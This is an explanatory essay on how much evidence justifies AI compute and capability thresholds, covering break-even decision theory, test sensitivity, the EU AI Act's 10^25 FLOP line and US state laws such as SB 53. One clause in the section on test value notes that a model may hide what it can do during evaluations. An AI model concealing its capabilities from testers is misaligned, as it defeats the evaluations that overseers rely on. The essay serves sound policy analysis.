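# How much evidence is enough to set AI capability and compute thresholds

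## The decision behind a threshold

An AI threshold is a limit, set in advance by a government or company, above which stricter rules apply to an AI model. These thresholds concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Others are based on an ability that would be dangerous if misused, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If a model exceeds a threshold, its developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model more thoroughly, guard it against theft or keep it off the market.

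Governments and companies set these thresholds early because precautions take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, adds that without a threshold fixed beforehand, decisions about safety may become ad hoc. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is difficult because tests sample a small part of what it can do and there are hardly any past AI disasters to count. Gathering more evidence also has drawbacks, since the model must be either in use or held back while a developer runs another test. How much evidence is enough to place a model above or below the threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and a little decision theory makes that connection exact.

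### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications. A capability threshold is a described ability at which the developer must have stricter safeguards. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. American aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

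Risk is what matters most. Compute is a proxy for capability because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and capability is a proxy for risk because more capable models can do more damage. Both proxies are imperfect. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a small model may be dangerous while a large one is harmless. A dangerous ability adds little risk if the people who would misuse it cannot access the model, or if society has prepared its defences. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

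Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and risk is the hardest. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but it needs a model to test before it can measure an ability, and to estimate risk it needs figures on attackers and defences that hardly anyone has. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. They would use risk thresholds mostly to help set the capability thresholds. A regulator or company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how an ability could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which risk would pass the limit. Until risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. The Frontier Model Forum takes much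 the same view and reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks. It lists how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question.

### Two actions and two errors

In the simplest case, the decision-maker can either restrict the model by applying the stricter rules or release it without them. The model is either safe without those rules or dangerous enough to need them.

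| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Over-regulation error: loss A | Right action: no loss |
| Release | Right action: no loss | Under-regulation error: loss B |

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting goes wrong only if the model is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × A. Releasing goes wrong only if the model is dangerous, so its expected loss is p × B. Restricting is the better choice when

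p × B > (1 − p) × A.

Adding p × A to both sides gives p × (A + B) > A, and hence the rule:

restrict when p > A / (A + B).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which the two actions have the same expected loss. It depends only on the ratio of B to A, so nobody needs to price either error in money, only to judge how many times worse one is than the other.

A and B measure how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in the same circumstances, so the zeros in the table don't mean that the right action has no downsides. B therefore includes only the part of the harm a dangerous model might do that the restriction would have prevented, minus any benefits the restriction would have taken away. If attackers can easily get around a safeguard, B is small even if the weapon is terrible.

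The numbers in this section are illustrative; nobody has measured A or B for an actual model. Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights, its numerical parameters, for anyone to download. It cannot recall them afterwards. If A = 1 and B = 19, the break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%. If the company instead hosts the model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse and close accounts, so suppose B falls to 4 while A stays at 1. The break-even probability is then 1/5, or 20%.

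Suppose that all the evidence together puts the probability of danger at 10%. If the company is deciding whether to publish the model, release has an expected loss of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 and restriction has one of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it should restrict. If it is deciding whether to host the model, release has an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and restriction still has one of 0.9, so it should release. The same test results are therefore good enough evidence of safety for hosting but not for publishing. When B is 19 times A, the company should restrict models on such evidence even though nine out of ten of them would turn out to be safe.

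Medical decision theorists have used this rule since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. This is the same formula, with H in place of A. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a legal version, "Kaplan's formula", under which a court should convict once the expected loss from acquitting a guilty person exceeds that from convicting an innocent one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is how lawyers conventionally describe the standard in civil cases, according to *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013). William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer would put the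 threshold at 10/11, about 91%. The threshold is high in criminal courts because acting wrongly is the worse error, and it falls well below one half when failing to act is worse, as with a catastrophic weapon.

The same rule applies to a compute threshold, which covers many models at once. If danger becomes more likely as training compute grows, the best threshold is the amount of compute at which a model has the break-even probability of being dangerous. The rule also shows why a poor proxy can still be useful. A duty to report a training run places little burden on the developer of a safe model, so A is small, and even weak evidence of danger can justify the duty if the reports help prevent a reasonable share of the harm. A ban on release is a much heavier burden and needs stronger evidence.

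### What a test result is worth

Two figures describe how well a test separates dangerous models from safe ones. Sensitivity is the probability that the test flags a dangerous model, and specificity is the probability that it clears a safe one.

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 models of the same type are dangerous. A company that knows only that its model has a 25% chance of being dangerous should restrict it, whether it plans to publish or host it. The company then runs a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Across the 1,000 models, the test would flag 175 of the 250 dangerous ones and miss 75. It would clear 675 of the 750 safe ones and wrongly flag 75. Of the 750 models that pass, 75 are dangerous, or 10%, as in the earlier example. Of the 250 that fail, 175 are dangerous, or 70%.

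The test is therefore useful for hosting, because a pass changes the decision from restrict to release. It doesn't change the decision about publishing, since the company should restrict after either a fail (70%) or a pass (10%). Economists call the gain from deciding after a test instead of before it the value of information, which is zero for publishing. A test with the same specificity would need a sensitivity of about 86% before a pass could justify publishing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out a general version of this reasoning for doctors, using two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat at once above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between, where the test is worth its risks.

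Sensitivity depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. A later project gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and working procedure around it, and the figure rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If weak elicitation lowers sensitivity in our example from 70% to 30%, the test misses 175 dangerous models. These make up almost 21% of the 850 models that pass, so a pass no longer justifies even hosting a model.

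Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can prove a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because nobody can tell whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Developers are more confident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests that help establish an upper bound by using all available tools, including further training of the model. The disagreement matters less than it appears to, because a decision-maker does not need proof that an ability is absent, only a probability below the break-even point. Barnett and Thiergart accept that where the worry is misuse by people, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the ability. They think this may be feasible in principle if testers have versions of the model without safety training, but they doubt that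 current tests achieve it. The testers' advantage shrinks when the attacker is a state, or when the model itself may hide what it can do.

A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that gives harmful answers at a certain rate with one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is one answer in 100, then 458 prompts without a harmful answer cut the odds that the model is the worse one by a factor of ten. If the higher rate is one in 1,000, then 520 clean prompts leave those odds at 77% of what they were. In the example, where the probability of danger starts at 25%, the clean result for the common harm lowers it to about 3%, which is low enough to publish. For the rare harm, the probability stays a little above 20%, which is too high even to host. Kaur's calculation assumes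 that the prompts are roughly independent; near-copies of the same question would provide less evidence.

### Rule-in, rule-out and the burden of proof

Developers distinguish rule-out evidence, which is strong enough to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, from rule-in evidence, which is strong enough to conclude that it has. Anthropic uses both terms in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its tests of the model. For one group of virology tasks, a score below 50% counts as ruling the threshold out, a score above 80% counts as ruling it in, and anything in between calls for more evaluation. These percentages are test scores, not probabilities of danger, so someone still has to judge what a score of 50% implies about p.

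Anthropic adds that ruling in is usually harder and more complex, since it typically takes trials with people to measure uplift, which is how much better they do a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. Most of its tests aim at ruling out. That leaves a wide middle ground in which nobody has shown the model to be either harmless or dangerous. The result there depends on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer bears the burden, the model stays restricted until someone rules the threshold out, but if the regulator bears it, the model stays unrestricted until someone rules the threshold in. Some developers take on the burden themselves through precautionary activation, which means applying the stricter safeguards because they cannot rule the threshold out, without concluding that the model has crossed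 it.

A burden of proof implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, and we can recover that judgment by running the formula backwards. A regulator that may restrict only models that are at least 80% likely to be dangerous is acting as if A, the harm of holding back a safe model, were four times B, the harm of letting a dangerous one through. A regulator that lets through only models below 5% is acting as if B were 19 times A. Either judgment might be right.

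Waiting for more evidence is also a decision, even if nobody states it as one. Taking no action until the evidence is in means release if the model is already in use, and restriction if it is not. With the probability of danger at 10% and B at 19, leaving published weights unrestricted during testing carries an expected loss of 1.9, more than twice the 0.9 for restricting them. In practice the company could no longer restrict published weights, which is one reason for setting B so high.

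Whether evidence is adequate depends on the decision it informs and the consequences of getting it wrong, so a decision-maker needs to consider these as well as the quality of the science. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise test designers to find out, before building a test, who will use the result, for which decision, and whether experts will interpret it or a system will turn it straight into a verdict. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), on tests of AI products, gives examples of results that support one action but not another. One verified severe failure can be reason enough to repair a product, though it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A comparison can show which of two configurations is better without showing that either is fit for use.

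### What the model leaves out

The formula takes A, B and p as given, and in real disputes people disagree about all of them.

Setting A and B requires weighing scientific progress and lost revenue against deaths, and the interests of people alive now against those of later generations. Older industries haven't agreed on an answer either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. Dutch nuclear rules allow a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people. For one that kills 1,000, a proportional limit would be one in ten million, but the actual limit is one in a billion. Giving large accidents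 this extra weight makes B larger than it would be if it were based only on expected deaths.

Modest differences in values can reverse a decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the decision-maker's own weighting of harms in the medical formula, and AI thresholds can include it too. Someone who gives three times as much weight to the benefits lost through restriction has A = 3 and B = 19, which gives a break-even probability of nearly 14%. They would publish the model that was held back at 10% in the earlier calculation. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that restricts its model bears much of A, while strangers would bear most of B, so if the company counts only its own losses, it will set a higher bar for restriction than the public would choose. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the more legitimate party to set acceptable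 levels of risk.

The probability p has no agreed source. There are few past incidents, so estimates rest on models and expert judgement. Companies know what their systems can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about who might attack and with what means. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates if a high one would stop a release. Two careful experts might put the same model at 2% and at 30%, and the formula gives the decision-maker no way to choose between them. Some decision rules don't need p, such as minimax regret, which picks the action that in the worst case falls least short of the best available choice.

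Finally, the choice is rarely between two actions. Koessler and colleagues describe schemes with several tiers, such as the one in British safety law, where a company whose risk is above a certain level must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the variety of possible release strategies among the things that make these decisions hard. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework under which a model that carries a high risk of some kinds of cyber misuse might still be released to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers.

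An intermediate option can change the answer substantially. In the publishing example, where A = 1 and B = 19, suppose the company can also limit access to vetted organisations, at a loss of 0.3 if the model is safe and 3 if it is dangerous. At a 10% probability of danger, vetted access has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.57, compared with 0.9 for restriction and 1.9 for publication. Vetted access is the best of the three options when the probability is between just under 2% and about 19%. The company therefore has two thresholds, at those probabilities, in place of the 5% at which publishing and restricting break even.

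## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

Under the European Union's AI Act, the number of operations used to train a model determines who bears the burden of proof. A company that uses more than 10^25 operations (FLOP) to train a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, must treat it as carrying "systemic risk" unless it can show otherwise. Below that line, the European Commission, the Union's executive, has to make the case for stricter rules. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million.

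A company may sell a model above the line, but it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The over-regulation loss A is therefore the cost of doing this work for a model that didn't need it, which is far smaller than the cost of keeping the model off the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

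### Who has to prove what

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The burden of proof moves between the provider and the Commission as follows.

| Step | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Passing 10^25 FLOP | The provider estimates its compute and notifies the Commission | The provider's estimate stands unless the Commission challenges it |
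| Rebuttal | The provider shows that the model presents no systemic risk | The stricter rules apply |
| Designation below the line | The Commission finds the model equivalent to the most advanced ones | The stricter rules do not apply |
| Reassessment of a designation | The provider brings new reasons | The designation stands |
| Moving the line | The Commission finds a change necessary | The line stays where it is |

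The stricter rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The law thus uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Its definition is also relative to other models rather than to a fixed level of danger.

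According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line or of learning that it will. If a provider doesn't notify it, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. In its answers to common questions, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before a large training run starts, since they have to reserve the computers in advance. Erben and colleagues reckon that providers know the total with high confidence in the last days or weeks before training, which typically takes two to six months. During training there is no finished model to test, so compute is the main evidence about p.

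A provider that wants to avoid the classification may send arguments with its notification. These arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds them insufficient, it must reject them. The provider therefore needs rule-out evidence, while the Commission can keep the model under the stricter rules without any rule-in evidence. The law doesn't give a probability at which an argument becomes sufficient, so we can't use the formula to work out how much worse lawmakers considered one error than the other. The word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers wanted few models to be exempt.

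The Commission's example of evidence that could work is proof that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Safeguards generally do not help, because in the Commission's view they make a systemic risk acceptable without removing it. The law uses precautionary activation, so the duties apply from the moment the model passes the line and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's case. A provider that notifies before training does not yet have the best evidence for a rebuttal, which would come from tests of the finished model. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare its design with existing models in the meantime, and the Commission says it may consider new information when it arrives.

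A provider whose model is below the line need not notify the Commission or follow the stricter rules unless the Commission designates the model. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. A provider with objective, detailed and new reasons may ask for reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after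 a refusal.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full new legislative process. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible causes. The article doesn't set a review date or specify how much evidence makes a change necessary. In practice, those who want a different threshold have to persuade the Commission to act.

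### Counting the operations

There are two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hence

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European line. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6% more. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula includes only the active ones.

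The second way uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the time they ran. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Chips usually achieve between 20% and 60% when training language models, so an outsider who knew only the number of chips and the 67 days could put the total anywhere from 1.9 to 5.7 × 10^25, but even the lowest of these figures puts Llama above the line.

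Near the line, the choice of method can decide whether a model crosses it. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work that put the largest difference at about a factor of two. Suppose a provider gets 1.4 × 10^25 from its hardware records and 0.8 × 10^25 from the formula. Erben and colleagues would require it to report both and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1.06 × 10^25, above the line. The Commission lets providers choose their method, so this provider could apparently use the formula and stay below the line.

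Deciding which operations to count can matter much more than the choice of method. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much compute to produce each move as to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves were made for that model at that stage of its training. They would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by another model, if other developers could reuse the data. The Commission counts this compute unless the data are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated them.

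Synthetic data could increase the total a great deal. Suppose a model the same size as the one in training writes 100 answers and the developer keeps only the best. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing all 100 answers takes about 200 operations per parameter for each token kept. Training on that token takes about six more. Counting the 99 discarded answers would therefore increase the compute for that part of the training about 25-fold, from 8 operations per parameter to 206. Erben and colleagues raise the discarded answers as one reason for leaving this compute out.

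These uncertainties also make false reports harder to detect. Erben and colleagues would treat a disagreement of more than tenfold between the two methods as evidence that a provider had broken the rules, but a twofold gap could arise from honest reporting. Cloud companies could check the figures against their own records, but around three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the legal power to demand such records is unclear.

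### A filter for ten or twenty models

Erben and colleagues accept that compute is a rough guide to danger. Their study builds on a 2024 paper in which Lennart Heim, one of the four authors, and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds. Regulators can know the compute figure early, and outsiders can check it without seeing a developer's secrets. Compute also rises with spending, so the duties fall on the developers with the most resources. Across 231 language models, those with more training compute were better at predicting text. But compute predicts performance on individual tasks poorly, and the danger may come from a single task, such as fixing a failed step in a virology experiment.

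They therefore recommend using the line to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. The 10^25 line may catch many more. The study forecasts how many models will have passed it by three dates from August 2025 to August 2026, and its bounds range from 25 to 2,007 across those dates. The forecast is too uncertain to use for staffing a regulator, but it shows why the choice of line matters.

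Suppose that 20 of the models above the line need the stricter rules. If there are 25 models above the line, each has an 80% chance of needing them, and applying the rules to every model is worthwhile as long as B is more than a quarter of A. If there are 2,007, the chance is 1%, and B must be about 99 times A. That might still be true, since the cost of testing a harmless model is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe. Whether the line is sensible or wasteful can therefore depend on how many models are above it, which the study left uncertain by a factor of about 80.

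Erben and colleagues recommended raising the line to 10^26, the figure in the American executive order of 2023. They thought 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also proposed reviewing the line twice a year. They considered keeping it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would make planning harder for developers, and a leading company could influence the line by choosing what to disclose.

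The study also treats it as a reason to raise the line if evaluations consistently find minimal risk in the models above it, because the line is then probably too strict. The reasoning is sound, but such findings need to meet two conditions before they justify raising it.

Raising the line from 10^25 to 10^26 operations changes nothing for a model trained with 10^27, so only results for models between the two lines bear on the decision. Evaluators must also test these models without their safeguards. If a model is harmless because its provider followed the stricter rules, its results don't show that the rules are unnecessary.

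There must also be enough test results. Suppose B is 99 times A, so that the break-even probability is 1%. Even with a perfect test, it would take about 300 clean results from randomly chosen models to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are dangerous. There may not be 300 models between the two lines. Testers could learn more by trying hard to draw out dangerous abilities from the few most capable models in that range. If those models show none, the weaker ones probably wouldn't either, although a small model with specialised training could be an exception.

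### The dispute over moving the line

The case for a higher line has grown with every year that the number has stayed the same. Negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, and the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Had the line risen at that rate, it would have reached 10^26 by the middle of 2025 and about 4 to 7 × 10^26 by August 2026, about 40 to 73 times its original level. Erben and colleagues proposed 10^26 in 2025, which was about right on this measure, but a year later it too would have been four to seven times too low.

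France and Germany were pressing for a higher line by July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also supported revising the line, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Act already lets providers rebut the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier route. A higher line would free every model below it, whatever the model can do, while a better rebuttal procedure would free only the models whose providers produce evidence.

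The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law. In February 2026, an internal Commission document listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to a LexisNexis digest, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. He wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the line in the coming months.

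Lawmakers then amended the Act but kept the threshold at 10^25 operations. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Commission's online text of Article 51, which includes those amendments, still gave 10^25 in late November, and the Commission's pages indicate that the threshold was unchanged at the start of December 2026.

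### Missed models and wasted supervision

The two sides of the dispute partly disagree about what the line is for. A line meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as training runs get bigger, while one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, a line that followed the ability would have fallen from 10^25 operations in December 2023 to about 1.6 × 10^24 in August 2026. A line that followed the most advanced models would by then have been at least 250 times higher than that.

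The Act's wording favours the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears, only when society's defences improve, for instance through better screening of DNA orders. Erben and colleagues count such adaptation among the reasons for raising the line, but it would need separate evidence, because nobody can infer it from the growth of compute.

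A compute threshold can miss capable models that were trained efficiently. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% of its original compute. They also cite V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as recent examples of greater ability for less compute. A mathematics score is weak evidence of danger, but a developer could use the same methods to improve a dangerous skill. Additional computation after training can also make a smaller model more capable, though Erben and colleagues consider that outside the scope of a training threshold.

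They would keep the line where it is in such cases and rely on designation. They call lowering the line a last resort because it would catch many old models along with the few efficient ones. Relying on designation is reasonable if the Commission can find a dangerous model in time, but a provider whose model is below the line need not notify anyone, and the Commission may learn of the danger only after release. If the provider has published the weights by then, designation cannot recall them. The under-regulation loss B is largest in the cases where designation is likely to come too late.

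When regulators supervise harmless models, small companies may find the testing expensive or avoid the European market, and officials have less time for dangerous models. Careless supervision of hundreds of models could also prevent less harm than close supervision of 20. Erben and colleagues put great weight on this argument, but it is weaker than it looks because the Act makes providers do most of the testing, and the Commission can choose which results to examine closely. Officials are already handling more than 20 cases. In October 2026, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 unnamed companies.

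A line that is somewhat too low is easier to correct than one that is somewhat too high, as long as rebuttals are quick and affordable. A provider whose harmless model falls above the line knows about it, has the evidence and wants to be released from the duties. But a provider has little reason to draw attention to a dangerous model below the line, and the Commission has to discover it with much less information. If rebuttals are slow, the stricter rules keep applying to harmless models, and the case for raising the line gets stronger.

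Raising the line would also reduce the evidence available for the next review. Models between the old line and the new one would no longer have to undergo the evaluations that could show whether the change was a mistake. The Commission could limit this loss by testing a sample of those models itself, or lawmakers could require only notification at 10^25 and the full duties at 10^26. Article 51 lets the Commission change the number and add benchmarks, but separating notification from the other duties would probably require new legislation.

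A higher threshold would be easiest to defend if the Commission first had a fast and dependable way to designate efficient models. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document setting out the Commission's plans for 2026 postponed work on the criteria for designation. According to LexisNexis, the same document gave priority to a review of the threshold. The Commission can still designate models under the criteria already in the Act. But if it raises the threshold before it has shown that it can use those criteria quickly, it will rely more on a procedure in which it bears the burden of proof and has the least information.

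## The American line at 10^26 operations and the dispute over evidence-based policy

Since 2023, a US executive order and several state bills have used the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, but have attached different duties to it. One of those bills, which California's governor vetoed, would have kept some models off the market. The state laws that passed mainly require developers to publish what they know. Over the same years, politicians and researchers argued about how much evidence of danger a legislature should have before it acts, often without saying which kind of duty they meant.

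### One number, different duties

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 let the Secretary of Commerce define which models developers had to report to the federal government. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, among other information. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

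California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but added a test that the training run cost more than $100 million. The European study estimated that 10^25 operations would cost $7 million, which implies about $70 million for 10^26. At that rate, the cost test would have been harder to meet than the compute test, and as computing got cheaper, more models above 10^26 operations would have fallen below the cost threshold.

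The bill would have imposed heavy duties on developers, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess the model, and it could not have released any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for a $100 million run, and 30% for a repeat offence.

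Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill's line would catch too few models and also burden too many. He argued first that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a line based on cost and compute could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, even if nobody used it in a risky setting. Missing some dangerous models is a reason to leave the others unregulated only if people become less careful because they think the law has dealt with the problem. Of the two objections, California's lawmakers went on to address the second, which concerns the over-regulation loss A.

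Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he had asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to analyse where frontier models were heading. Li had criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Her working group published its advice in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September, exactly a year after the veto. The AGORA database of AI laws has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

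| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 spent on fine-tuning a covered model | Over 10^26, including later modifications |
| Money | No test | Training cost over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | Yearly revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Main duties | Report test results to the government | Prepare safeguards before training, hire an auditor, release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report serious incidents |
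| Who can move the line | The Secretary of Commerce | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |

Under SB 53, any developer above the line must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These large developers must follow their framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The civil penalties, at most $1 million per violation, apply only to them.

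SB 53 contains no power to stop a model's release. It keeps the compute threshold that Newsom criticised in 2024, although, according to its findings, models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the Illinois governor signed on 6 July 2026, closely resemble the Californian law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, because developers will offer their advanced models in all three states. Illinois has the same $500 million revenue test, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois and New York both allow 72 hours for reporting an incident, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The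 largest difference is that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that advocates had wanted audits in the other two laws, but neither law kept the provision.

### What lighter duties do to the evidence bar

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on certain food ingredients is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. SB 1047 would have included both kinds, and SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation.

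Suppose disclosure would cost the developer of a safe model one unit, and a ban would cost it 100. If a ban would avert 900 units of harm from a dangerous model, the break-even formula gives a probability of 100/1,000, or 10%. If disclosure would avert 49 units, its break-even probability is 1/50, or 2%. A legislature that puts the probability of danger at 5% can justify disclosure but not a ban, even though disclosure would avert only about a twentieth as much harm.

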